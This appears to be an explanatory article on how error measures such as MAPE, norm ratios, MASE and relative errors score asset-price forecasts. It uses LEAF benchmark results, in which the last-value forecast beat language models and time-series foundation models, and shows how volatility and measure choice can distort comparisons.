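Someone who forecasts only currencies will seem about eight times as accurate as someone who forecasts only cryptocurrencies, even if both just repeat the latest price. A similar difference in volatility may fully explain why *PriceSeer*'s models had much lower errors in consumer defensive shares than in healthcare. Repeating the latest price would produce the same three-day errors if daily volatility were 0.4% to 1.2% in the first sector and 2.7% to 3.1% in the second, which is plausible for soap makers and drug developers.

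Volatility can differ as much between periods as between assets. If a share's daily volatility is 2.5% in one half-year and 0.8% in the next, the no-skill score over seven days falls from 3.8% to 1.2%. A research group that tested its model in the second half-year could therefore report an error two-thirds lower than a group that tested in the first, even if its model was no better.

In an average over assets, the volatile ones also offer the most room to lower the average. For the currency, share and coin in the table, the no-skill average over seven days is 3.07%. Cutting the coin's errors by a tenth lowers it by 0.20 percentage points, while cutting the currency's errors by a tenth lowers it by 0.03. A forecaster would have to eliminate 40% of the currency's errors, which would be very difficult, to gain as much as from a 5% improvement on the coin. Adding a second currency to the list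 lowers the average from 3.07% to 2.50% without any improvement in the forecasts.

### Price forecasts in LEAF

The scores in the LEAF benchmark would be uninformative without the last-value forecast, which beat every other method on market prices. Tan and colleagues used 30 large-company shares, including Apple, Nvidia, Coca-Cola and Pfizer, between April and September 2026, and ten commodities (energy, metals and crops) between October 2025 and February 2026. Each model received 14 days of history and forecast the next 3 or 7 days. There were 1,380 three-day forecasts for shares (46 per share) and 340 for commodities.

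The price comparison covers five language models, each tested with prices alone and with news events added. It also includes Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0, two time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many different series. The table gives each method's MAPE.

| Method | Shares, 3 days | Shares, 7 days | Commodities, 3 days | Commodities, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.539% | 3.619% | 2.540% | 3.236% |
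| Best language model | 2.606% | 3.751% | 2.620% | 3.285% |
| Chronos-2 | 2.691% | 3.934% | 2.734% | 3.630% |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 2.909% | 4.157% | 2.840% | 3.741% |
| Historical mean | 4.865% | 5.619% | 4.325% | 4.763% |

The best language models were Claude Sonnet 5 for shares and Claude 4.6 Opus for commodities, both given news. Their errors were only 1.5% to 3.6% higher than the error from repeating the last value.

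An error of 2.6% on share prices mostly reflects the shares' volatility. If each score averages over every day up to the horizon, the formula gives an error of 1.10s at three days and 1.54s at seven, where s is the daily volatility. The share scores for the last-value forecast then imply a daily volatility of 2.3% at three days and 2.4% at seven, so the errors grew almost exactly as they would for a random walk. On shares with a daily volatility of 1%, the same forecast would have had errors of little more than 1% without being any more skilful.

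A language model may also score well, even when prices aren't calm, because it remembers them from its training data. Tan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only prices and asked whether shares would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. It was right 66.9% of the time on dates from January 2023 to June 2024, which its training data may have covered, and 37.3% of the time on dates from October 2025 to April 2026.

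### Is price forecasting infeasible?

Tan and colleagues claim that exact price forecasts are infeasible. They base this on these results and on the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices quickly absorb all public information. If the theory is right, only unforeseeable news moves prices, so future changes are random noise around zero and the current price is the best possible forecast.

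The results are consistent with this but do not prove it. Over a few months, seven models forecast less accurately than repeating the last value, but another model might do better. Theory doesn't settle the matter either, because returns in efficient markets can be partly predictable if investors demand more compensation for risk at some times than at others. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) make this point in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* and do not treat predictability as proof of mispricing.

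The word "exact" also makes the claim too easy to defend, because a forecast can beat the last value without predicting exact prices. A forecast that explained 1% of the variance of price changes would lower the expected error by about 0.5%, from 2.539% to 2.526% on LEAF's shares. An improvement that small would be very hard to detect with only 46 forecasts per share and shares that tend to move together.

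LEAF's own numbers even hint at some information. The price table has a column headed DLV, apparently the average percentage by which a model's forecast differs from the last value. If these differences were pure noise, the model's error would be roughly

√(last value's error² + DLV²)

This calculation would be exact if both parts were normal and independent. For Claude 4.6 Opus with prices alone, the three-day figure for shares is √(2.539² + 0.825²) = 2.67%, and the model scored 2.68%, about what it would have scored by adding random numbers to the latest price. For Claude Sonnet 5 with news, the same calculation gives 2.70%, but the model scored 2.61%. With news, all five language models did better than pure noise on both asset types and at both horizons.

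The models may therefore have learned something from the news but moved their forecasts too far. By the same arithmetic, moving only about 30% of the way from the last price to Sonnet 5's forecast would have scored 2.53%, slightly better than using the last price itself. The 30% was chosen in hindsight, so it would need to be tested on new data.

Most other finance studies that include the last value as a forecast find it at least as accurate as the models they test. Sitaula and Opitz trained five kinds of linear regression and 24 neural-network designs on the S&P 500, with 30 training runs for each network. None had a lower average error than the last value, which had a MAPE of 0.817% against 0.837% for the best model. They then averaged ten copies of each of their two leading networks. The last value still had a lower squared error, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.18 and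 0.25), and they say that 966 days were too few to show a meaningful difference in either direction.

They also describe practices that make similar networks look better in published results. Some researchers smooth the test prices before scoring, leave out the comparison with the last-value forecast, and report only the best of many training runs. They estimate that these practices together can produce a reported error of 34 index points when the true error is about 55.

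*Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026) surveys the literature and finds no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat a no-change forecast, which uses today's price as the prediction, one to six months ahead across different market conditions. Its evidence at monthly horizons comes from a single preprint, which Baquero co-wrote. In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, the no-change forecast likewise ranked first among ten models at one and three months.

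Results are different at a one-day horizon. Baquero cites a 2023 study by Gradojevic and others in which a machine-learning model significantly beat the random walk on daily Bitcoin data, though not on hourly data. He also cites a 2022 study in which simple statistical models beat it for some of 13 cryptocurrencies. These results suggest that beating the random walk is hard and depends on the asset and horizon, but is not infeasible.

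### Direction and trading value

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, object to point errors altogether. Writing from a hedge fund's perspective, they note that using today's close as the forecast for tomorrow usually gives a very small squared error but is meaningless for trading. They would rather measure profit and loss, risk-adjusted returns, and the largest fall in a portfolio's value.

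A forecast's error can be a poor guide to the profit from trading on it. If a share rises or falls by 1% every day, using the last price as the forecast gives an error of 1%. A forecaster who predicts moves of 0.1% and gets the direction right 55% of the time has an average error of 0.99%, which is barely lower. Yet trading on those forecasts earns 0.1% a day on average, or about 25% a year, before costs. Another forecaster always gets the direction right but predicts moves of 3%. The error is about 2%, twice that of using the last price, but trading on these forecasts earns 1% a day before costs.

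In Zhang and Zhang's example, a strategy that earns 0.30% a day returns 113% over a year. An extra trading cost of 0.10% a day reduces that return to 65%. The same cost would eliminate the 55% forecaster's profit.

High directional accuracy can also reflect price behaviour rather than skill, because shares rise more often than they fall. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) began with a fine-tuned version of TimesFM that seemed to predict direction with about 80% accuracy on roughly 45 test windows. In a repeat with many more shares, the model was right 62.6% of the time at a horizon of 128 trading days, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time.

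Cheung then scored the fine-tuned model on shares it had not seen in training, from the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy NASDAQ-100. Its mean absolute error was 7% lower than the original TimesFM's on the S&P 500 and 5% lower on the NASDAQ-100. Against a naive baseline it was 2.6% better on the first and 1% worse on the second, which Cheung counts as a tie. Its accuracy on direction was no better than always predicting a rise. A lower point error than another model's thus came with no measurable skill at direction. (Cheung used today's index members, which leaves out companies that shrank or failed and so exaggerates how often shares rise. At 128 days there were also too few independent windows for a significance test.)

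LEAF's direction results need the same correction. Tan and colleagues compare them with random guessing, which is right a third of the time with three classes. But about 42% of their labels for large-company shares were falls of more than 0.5%, so always predicting a fall would have scored about 42%. The best model with news reached 44% at a one-day horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a stronger sign of skill, as it was right 52% of the time on the cases it rated most predictable and 35% on those it rated least predictable. This pattern disappeared without news, and it was weaker for Claude 4.6 Opus, at 43% against 34%.

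If that skill is real, it also undermines the infeasibility claim. When a rise is more likely than a fall, the median of tomorrow's price is above today's price, so a forecast moved slightly towards that median has a lower expected absolute error than a forecast that repeats today's price.

Even genuine predictability may not produce trading profits. Baquero describes a study by Arain and Snudden (2025) that tested 12 indices as predictors of Bitcoin. Most produced no trading profit even when they improved forecasts significantly, and only two earned significant excess profits, both during large price swings. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports on a live contest in which participants forecast the relative performance of assets and also chose investments. Across all participants, forecasting and investment performance were almost uncorrelated. This probably understates the link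 between them, since some participants seem to have skipped the forecasting task to concentrate on investing.

The obvious reply to Zhang and Zhang is that a point-error measure is not meant to measure profit. An importer who has to pay a supplier in euros next month needs a forecast close to the future exchange rate, and the latest rate is a good one. Profit is also a noisy measure of forecasting, because it depends on the trading rule, position sizes and costs. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, take a middle position, noting that point error alone cannot capture the cost of an unprofitable trade and that evaluation in finance covers returns as well as forecast scores.

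The reply is right about what the measure is for, but it doesn't justify advertising a low ratio as a reason to trade. A low ratio can still reflect a calm price rather than skill. If the importer's adviser has an error of 0.8% on the euro, the importer can't tell whether the advice was any better than using today's rate as the forecast.

### Forecasting returns instead of prices

When the target is the return, the last-value forecast becomes a forecast of zero, and its score no longer depends on volatility. Rahimikia and colleagues used this approach in one of the largest tests of foundation models in finance, with daily share returns from 94 countries and regions between 1990 and 2023. They subtracted the risk-free interest rate from each return and measured accuracy as

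R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

where r is the actual return and r̂ the forecast. The fraction is the square of the L2 norm ratio on returns. A forecast of zero scores 0, a perfect forecast scores 1, and anything worse than zero is negative.

On US shares from 2001 to 2023, the best-known models had R² values below zero. Without further training, the largest version of Chronos had an R² of −46.86% when given five days of history and −1.37% when given 512 days. CatBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, scored −0.03% with 512 days and predicted the direction correctly 51.16% of the time.

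Measuring errors on price levels would have hidden the worst of these failures. An R² of −46.86% means that the typical error is 1.21 times that of the zero forecast. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, the L2 norm ratio on prices would be about 2.4%, which would look respectable unless it were reported alongside the 2.0% obtained by using the last value as the forecast.

Even when error is measured on returns, it can be a poor guide to a forecast's trading value. Rahimikia and colleagues also ranked the shares each day by forecast return, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. With CatBoost's forecasts, this portfolio earned 47% a year before costs, even though their R² was −0.03%. Chronos with 512 days of history earned 20%, and a small version trained only on financial data earned 37%. The portfolio uses only the order of the forecasts, so making them all ten times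 too large would not change its return but would greatly lower R².

These profits are mostly theoretical, because the portfolio trades every day. At the study's highest trading cost, 0.4%, every model in its cost comparison earned less than the risk-free rate. At 0.2%, some stayed profitable.

Volatility still affects how much weight each share has in R². Both sums run over all shares, so a share with a daily volatility of 4% counts about seven times as much as one at 1.5%, and turbulent days outweigh calm ones in the same way. Computing R² for each share and then averaging would give all shares equal weight, but the individual scores would be much noisier.

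## Which forecast earns the best expected score

Volatility affects both the score and which number a forecaster should submit. A forecaster who is unsure about next month's price assigns probabilities to a range of prices, but a point forecast is a single number. The error measure determines which number has the best expected score.

Suppose a token will be worth 1, 2 or 6 dollars next month, with equal probability. The median is 2 dollars and the mean is 3. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts.

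| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2.00 | 8.67 | 44% |
| $2 | 1.67 | 5.67 | 56% |
| $3 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 100% |

The forecast with the best expected score depends on the error measure. For absolute error, it is the median. Raising a forecast by one cent adds a cent to the error if the price turns out lower and removes a cent if it turns out higher, so raising it reduces the expected error until half of the probability lies on each side. For squared error, the best forecast is the mean. A small change in the forecast affects the squared error in proportion to the outcome's distance from the forecast, and the effects of higher and lower outcomes balance at the mean.

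### Dividing by the outcome

Under MAPE, raising the forecast by one cent changes the score by one cent divided by the price that occurs, so low prices count for more. In the example, the three outcomes have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/6, so the 1-dollar outcome has 60% of the total weight and the weighted median is 1 dollar. In general, if f(y) is the probability density of the price, the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y.

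Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved a general version of this result. If you multiply a measure by any weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast is still the same statistic (such as a median or a mean), but calculated after applying that weight to the distribution.

The usual model for a future price is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price is normal. Let μ be the mean of the log price at the target date and s its standard deviation, so that the median price is e^μ. (Here s covers the whole period up to the target date, not a single day.) With u for the log price, dividing by the price means multiplying the density by e^(−u). The exponent becomes

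−(u − μ)²/2s² − u = −(u − (μ − s²))²/2s² + constant

This is again a normal distribution with the same spread, but its centre has moved down by s². Hence

best forecast under MAPE = median × e^(−s²)

For squared percentage errors, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives a weighted mean, a result that Gneiting credits to Park and Stefanski (1998):

E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] = e^(−μ + s²/2) / e^(−2μ + 2s²) = median × e^(−1.5s²)

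| Measure | Best forecast, s = 0.1 | Best forecast, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5% above the median | 13% above |
| Absolute error | the median | the median |
| MAPE | 1.0% below | 22% below |
| Squared percentage error | 1.5% below | 31% below |

A forecaster who knows the true distribution and reports its median has an expected MAPE e^(s²/2) times the lowest possible. With s = 0.5, the expected MAPE is 43.4% for the median and 50.5% for the mean, and the lowest possible is 38.3%. Cutting the forecasts by a fifth would look like a gain in accuracy, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the price.

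### The same pull over a window

The denominator of the L1 norm ratio depends on the path the price takes, so the forecaster doesn't know it when making the forecast. The expected score therefore weights each possible path by one over its norm, and the best forecast for each day is the median of that day's price under these weights.

Suppose a share at 100 dollars will jump tomorrow to either 50 or 200 and then stay there for the rest of a four-day window. The prices total 200 dollars on the low path and 800 on the high path, so errors on the low path get four times the weight. Predicting 50 every day therefore earns the best expected score unless the rise is more than four times as likely as the fall. A longer window would not change this, because each price on the high path is four times the price on the low path.

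The result is very different if each day's price is independently 50 or 200 with equal odds. A low price on one day then gives no information about the other days, which usually make up most of the total. Over four days, a low price has only 1.43 times the weight of a high one, and over 100 days only 1.01 times.

*Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, shows the same contrast with an example from Kolassa and Martin (2011) about forecasting the rolls of a fair die. Predicting the average, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while predicting 2 gives 52%. But over a long run of rolls the L1 norm ratio is about 43% for 3.5 and 52% for 2, so the sensible forecast, 3.5, scores better.

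Asset prices behave more like the share than the dice, because a random walk that falls early tends to stay low. For moderate volatility, the pull on a given day, measured on the log scale, is roughly the covariance between that day's log price and the average log price of the window. For independent days with the same spread, this is s²/n in a window of n days. For a random walk with daily volatility v, forecast from the start of the window, the pull on day t is about

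v² · t · (1 − (t − 1)/2n)

In a seven-day window, the pull is v² on the first day, the same as under MAPE, and 4v² on the last, compared with 7v² under MAPE. The norm ratio therefore weakens the pull but doesn't remove it. If the forecaster instead makes a new one-day forecast every day, the earlier prices are already known and only the rest of the total is uncertain, so the pull declines from v² on the first day to v²/n on the last.

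The median is the best forecast under the L1 norm ratio if the denominator is fixed in advance, and nearly the best for a long window of independent values. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on evaluating forecasts of totals and their parts, treats the ratio as just a scaled MAE, which would make the median best in every case. Over a window of one day, however, the ratio is a percentage error, so the best forecast is the one that minimises expected MAPE. In the commentary's example, a skewed distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, that forecast is 0.693.

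### The L2 ratio and its square

Under the square of the L2 norm ratio, the best forecast for each day is the mean price across paths, with each path weighted by one over its sum of squared prices. The unsquared ratio has a different best forecast. For a single day, it equals the absolute percentage error, so if the price is lognormal, the best forecast is the median times e^(−s²), compared with the median times e^(−1.5s²) for the squared ratio.

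When a forecast covers several days, the best one under the L2 ratio is the list of prices with the smallest weighted average distance from the possible price paths. This list has no simple formula, but it is close to the mean when there are many days and their prices are nearly independent.

Squaring the ratios can't change the ranking of forecasters within one window, but it can once an analyst averages over windows or assets. For example, a forecaster with ratios of 1% and 5% on two assets beats one with 3.5% on both when the ratios are averaged (3% against 3.5%), but loses when the squared ratios are averaged. If a report gives only "the L2 error" without saying whether it is squared, forecasters can't tell which target to aim for.

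The geometric mean doesn't solve the problem either. The denominator cancels, but very small errors then count heavily, which favours forecasts where outcomes are most concentrated. For a lognormal price with one target day and a small s, the best forecast is about e^(−s²/2) times the median, which is roughly half as far below the median as the best forecast under MAPE.

### A pessimist beats a statistician

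Gneiting illustrated this problem with a simulated, highly volatile asset value. His "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always predicts 5, and a "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. After 100,000 daily forecasts, the pessimist's mean percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

A forecaster who knew the measure could have done far better still by predicting 0.0000000001 every day, which gave a percentage error of 100%. In this simulation, a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected percentage error, so no positive forecast is the best.

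The statistician lost partly by reporting the mean, which was more than twice the median, the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. For this reason, the pessimist also won narrowly on plain absolute error, which involves no division, by 0.96 to 0.97. The simulated value is also the square of a normal variable, so it is often extremely close to zero. Few assets with a market price behave like that, so the lognormal figures are a better guide to the usual size of the pull.

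The pattern also appears in real share price forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining stock analysts' forecasts. Methods that always gave a lower number than the mean or median forecast generally scored better on percentage errors, while those that always gave a higher number did better when the errors were divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. The theory also predicts this second result, because dividing by the forecast raises the best forecast for a lognormal price to the median times e^(s²).

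MAPE's bias toward low forecasts matters even if nobody trains a model on percentage errors. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you’re precise?* points out that choosing the model that scores best on an error measure also biases the forecasts toward what that measure rewards. An analyst who tries fifty models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE will tend to keep one that forecasts low.

### The log of forecast over actual

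Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, argues against MAPE mainly because it systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. He notes that few practitioners know this. It happens because only an overestimate can have a percentage error above 100%.

His alternative is the log accuracy ratio,

ln(forecast / actual)

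which is zero for a perfect forecast. If a share closes at 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 have percentage errors of 50% and 100%, but log ratios of −0.69 and 0.69. An analyst then averages the absolute values or the squares. For small misses the result is close to the percentage error, so a forecast 5% too high has a log ratio of 0.049.

Tofallis compared how well the two measures chose between prediction models and found the log ratio far superior. He used simulated data in which a random factor multiplies the true value, so the scatter grows with that value, as it does for most prices. This design suits the log ratio because multiplicative errors become additive on a log scale. Its advantage could be smaller if errors had the same dollar size at every price level.

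Under the absolute log ratio, the median of the price earns the best expected score, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome is in the middle. Tofallis proved that a regression fitted by least squares to the log ratio predicts the geometric mean. For a lognormal price this equals the median, so the forecast is no longer lowered by the factor e^(−s²). These forecasts are still too low for anyone who needs the mean, by 12% when s = 0.5.

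The measure also removes the choice of denominator. In an earlier paper on regression, Tofallis recommended relating errors to observed rather than predicted values for investments traded on the stock market. With the log ratio, swapping forecast and actual only changes the sign. For prices, the log ratio is also the error of the implied log return, since today's price cancels:

ln(forecast / actual) = ln(forecast / today) − ln(actual / today)

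It is therefore scale-free, but it still depends on volatility, so a calm price gives a low score here as well.

The log ratio requires positive prices and forecasts. It is undefined for oil at −36.98 dollars and for a token at zero, and a forecast of zero has an infinite error. It also heavily penalizes forecasts very close to zero, which is an advantage because Gneiting's pessimist could no longer win by predicting prices near zero.

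*TARE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long supercomputer jobs will run, uses the absolute log ratio because runtimes also span a wide range of scales. It warns that a predictor can score competitively and still underestimate too often. Equal penalties in both directions remove the incentive to forecast low, but the score does not show whether a forecaster does so anyway. The share of forecasts that fell below the outcome does show this, and is simple to report alongside the score.

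### Choosing the target before the measure

Gneiting considers it meaningless to ask for a forecast without specifying either the statistic wanted or the measure that will score it. He proposes that the organiser either announce the measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to submit, or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean or the median. In the second case, the Measure should be consistent for that statistic, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting something else.

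Kolassa (2020) made a similar case in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 competition. Different measures call for different one-number summaries of the same distribution, so a single set of forecasts generally can't be the best under all of them. Many studies score one set of forecasts by RMSE, MAE and MAPE, although each of these measures calls for a different summary.

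Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends starting with how the forecast will be used, working out which statistic that use needs, choosing a measure consistent with that statistic, and building the model last. In his example, a lognormal series has a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5, but the best forecast under MAPE is about 1.

A fund manager who wants the expected value of a portfolio needs mean forecasts, because only means always add up to the forecast for the total. The 2022 commentary gives an example in which the best forecasts under MAPE do not add up. Two independent quantities each have a best forecast of 0.693, for a sum of 1.386, but the best forecast of their total is 2.674. If the quantities have a correlation of 0.78, the best forecast of their total is 1.667. A manager who added up the individual forecasts would undervalue the portfolio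 in both cases.

An announced measure can favor forecasts above or below the median if that suits the user's losses. If a user's loss is proportional to the percentage error, the best forecast for that user is below the median. Few investors have such losses, because that would mean losing twice as much from predicting 200 for a share that closes at 100 as from predicting 100 for one that closes at 200.

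### How much this matters for prices

The pull may be tiny for the forecasts people usually compare. For a random walk, s² is the squared daily volatility times the number of days, so the pull is easy to calculate for the currency, share and coin in the previous section. The table shows how far the best forecast under MAPE lies below the median.

| Days ahead | Currency (0.5% a day) | Share (1.5%) | Coin (4%) |
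|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 5.5% | 33% |

Forecasting below the median gains even less. Compared with forecasting the median, it lowers the expected MAPE by 0.08% of its value for the share at seven days, which no realistic test could detect, and by 0.6% for the coin. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, also supports the reply, since it found that measures differed only slightly in how they ranked methods.

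Over a few days, an analyst forecasting shares or currencies can ignore MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. The case for ignoring it is weaker for volatile assets and longer horizons. At 30 days, forecasting low improves the coin's score by 2.4%. If the expected price equals today's price, the median is already lower, and the best forecast under MAPE is 6.9% below today's price. Submitting that forecast every month would beat the last-value forecast by about 5% on average, without any knowledge of the price's direction. That margin is larger than the gaps between the last-value forecast and the best language models in LEAF, though LEAF used shorter horizons and less volatile assets.

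The pull can also hide a real trend over long horizons. Suppose a share's expected price rises by 10% a year and its daily volatility is 1.5%. The median a year ahead is about 7% above today's price, but the forecast with the best expected MAPE is only 1% above. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 10% rise would have a worse expected score than one who repeated today's price.

Similar average rankings across measures are only weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because most forecasting methods don't try to exploit the measure. Rankings can change even without such attempts. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared six forecasting methods on simulated series from eight processes. On one process, a seasonal version of the last-value forecast had the lowest MAPE, 2.36 against 2.86 for an automatically selected ARIMA model, but ARIMA had the lowest mean absolute scaled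 error at every series length from 48 observations up. The paper attributes the change to MAPE's asymmetry, but the two measures also weight series and time steps differently, which may also contribute.

MAPE can favor very low forecasts even for calm assets, because daily volatility is a poor guide to the risk of a rare crash. Suppose a stablecoin has a 98% chance of being worth a dollar in a year and a 2% chance of collapsing to one cent. Predicting a dollar has an expected MAPE of 198%, because a collapse would produce an error of 9,900%. Predicting one cent has an expected MAPE of only 97%, and it is the better forecast whenever the probability of collapse exceeds about 1%. Under the absolute log ratio, a dollar remains the best forecast until collapse is more likely than not.

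## Dividing by the error of a simple forecast instead

A benchmark-relative measure divides a forecaster's error by the error of a simple forecast, usually the last value, for the same asset. This removes most of the effect of volatility, because a turbulent price makes both errors larger. The price level cancels too. If e lists the forecaster's errors, b the last-value forecast's errors and y the observed prices, then

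(‖e‖ / ‖y‖) / (‖b‖ / ‖y‖) = ‖e‖ / ‖b‖

Publishing a forecast's norm ratio next to that of the last-value forecast therefore gives readers enough to compare the two. The table gives both ratios for the second to fourth days of the three-asset example, using the L1 norm.

| | Large coin | Share | Token | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, norm ratio | 2.2% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
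| A, relative to last value | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| B, relative to last value | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Both forecasters beat the last-value forecast on every asset, which we could not tell from their norm ratios alone. The token also affects the average less, making up 38% of A's total here compared with 77% of A's total norm ratio.

### Five measures and their denominators

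The oldest of the common measures is Theil's U2, which Armstrong and Collopy trace to a 1966 book by the economist Henri Theil. It divides the forecaster's RMSE by that of the random walk:

U2 = √Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / √Σ(yₜ − lₜ)²

Here ŷₜ is the forecast and lₜ is the last value known at the time of the forecast. A's U2 on the coin is 600 / 1,414, or 0.42. U2 never became widely used outside economics, and only 2% of the 145 experts in the 1982 survey preferred it.

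Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error (RAE) as a version of U2 that is easier to explain. Suppose a method forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the outcome is 115. The method's error is 5 and the random walk's is 10, so the RAE is 5/10, or 0.5. For a single forecast, U2 gives the same number. To combine RAEs across several series, Armstrong and Collopy take the geometric mean (GMRAE) or the median (MdRAE).

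The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) comes from Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Its denominator comes from the training period, before the forecasts begin:

MASE = mean of |eₜ| in the evaluation window / mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the training period

For seasonal data, the denominator compares each value with the one a full season earlier.

Researchers who forecast electricity prices often use the relative MAE (rMAE) instead. It has the same numerator as MASE but divides by the MAE of a naive forecast over the evaluation window. The formula in *rMAE*, a documentation page for the electricity-forecasting library epftoolbox, covers one-step forecasts. For longer horizons, the naive forecast must have the same horizon as the forecast being evaluated.

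AvgRelMAE, from Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, extends this to many series. Let rᵢ be the forecaster's MAE on series i divided by the benchmark's, and nᵢ the number of forecasts for that series. Then

AvgRelMAE = (∏ rᵢ^nᵢ)^(1/Σnᵢ)

With equal numbers of forecasts this is the plain geometric mean, so A scores 0.63 and B 0.50 in the example.

| Measure | Denominator | Meaning of a score of 1 |
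|---|---|---|
| Theil's U2 | Last value's RMSE, same window and horizon | Same RMSE as the last value |
| RAE | Last value's absolute error on one forecast | As far off as the last value |
| MASE | Average one-step change in the training period | Errors as large as the average past one-step change |
| rMAE | Naive forecast's MAE, same window | Same MAE as the naive forecast |
| AvgRelMAE | Benchmark's MAE on each series | Proportional gains and losses against the benchmark balance out |

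A score also depends on which simple forecast the analyst chose. In an epftoolbox example, a neural network's forecasts for the Nordic power market from December 2016 to December 2018 have an rMAE of 0.40 when the simple forecast is the price one week earlier. The rMAE is 0.53 against a stronger simple forecast, which uses the previous day's price from Tuesday to Friday and the price one week earlier on the other days.

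A week-old price would be a weak benchmark for forecasts of asset prices. If prices follow a random walk, the average move over five trading days is √5 times the average daily move, so a forecaster who repeated yesterday's close would score 0.45 against that benchmark.

### Why a MASE of 1 is not a tie with the last value

For one-day forecasts in an unchanged market, a MASE above 1 roughly means that the forecast was less accurate than the last-value forecast. This does not hold over longer horizons, because MASE divides multi-step errors by one-step changes.

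On a random walk, the last-value forecast's error grows with the square root of the horizon, so its MASE is about 2.6 at seven days and 5.5 at thirty. Averaged over days 1 to 7, it is 1.93. A forecaster who beat the last-value forecast by 10% over that week would have a MASE of 1.74, which would look like a failure to anyone expecting a number below 1. As Hyndman and Koehler correctly explain, a MASE of 2 means that the errors are on average about twice the naive method's one-step errors in the training data.

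A calm training period also inflates the score. If a share moved by 0.5% a day in the training period and moves by 2% a day in the evaluation window, the last-value forecast has a one-day MASE of 4. If the two periods were swapped, its MASE would be 0.25, and a forecaster with twice its error would still score 0.5. epftoolbox raises this objection for electricity prices, which may spike in either period.

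For assets whose price has risen a lot, the problem arises even at constant volatility, because the denominator is in dollars. If a coin averaged 5,000 dollars in the training period, now trades at 60,000, and moves by 3% a day throughout, its average past move was 150 dollars and its current one is 1,800, so the last-value forecast has a MASE of 12. Computing MASE on log prices would remove this effect, but not the effect of a change in volatility.

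epftoolbox also points out that models trained on different stretches of history have different denominators. Two forecasters could submit identical forecasts, one with a model trained on the past year and one with a model trained on the past month, and get different scores. An organiser can prevent this by fixing one scaling period for everybody.

The denominator is also unreliable for assets with short histories, such as newly listed tokens. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?*, seasonal series of 24 observations left only 12 differences for calculating the denominator. The denominator's standard deviation across series from the same process was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for series of 200 observations.

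MASE has an advantage over the other measures because its denominator is known before the evaluation window starts. The denominator therefore cannot give some outcomes more weight than others, and forecasting the median gives the best expected score.

### Benchmarks with almost no error

Dividing by the error of the last-value forecast in the evaluation window makes a score of 1 easy to interpret, but that error can be close to zero. Suppose the price of a $1 stablecoin moves by a hundredth of a cent a day on average and a forecaster misses it by a tenth of a cent. The norm ratio is only 0.1%, but the relative error is 10.

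If the same forecaster's error is 10% lower than the last-value forecast's on nine other assets, the arithmetic mean of the relative errors over all ten is 1.81, and even the geometric mean is 1.15. The calmest assets can dominate an average of relative errors, unlike an average norm ratio, which volatile assets dominate.

If an exchange halts trading in a share for the whole window, the last-value forecast has zero error. A forecast of any other price then has an infinite relative error, and a forecast of the same price has an undefined one, because it is zero divided by zero. MASE is still defined as long as the price moved at some point in the training period. A halt during training still distorts it, since a share that did not trade on half of the training days has about half the usual denominator and twice the usual score.

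Hyndman and Koehler note that consecutive equal values, such as unchanged prices, are very common in real data. In their comparison, MASE was the only measure that worked on all three example series.

The RAE is unreliable even when the benchmark's error is close to zero but not exactly zero. Hyndman and Koehler state that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. If the last value's error b can take any value around zero, the chance that |b| is below a small number x is roughly proportional to x. The expected value of 1/|b| then contains the integral of 1/x down to zero, which is infinite. Every forecast that differs from the last value therefore has an infinite expected RAE, while the last value itself has an expected RAE of 1, so repeating the latest price would have the best expected score in a contest scored by average RAE.

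The RAE also favours forecasts closer to the last price when the score is finite. Suppose a share at 100 dollars has a 40% chance of closing at 101 and a 60% chance of closing at 104. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 104. Under the RAE, an error counts four times as much if the share closes at 101 as it does if the share closes at 104, so the best forecast is 101.

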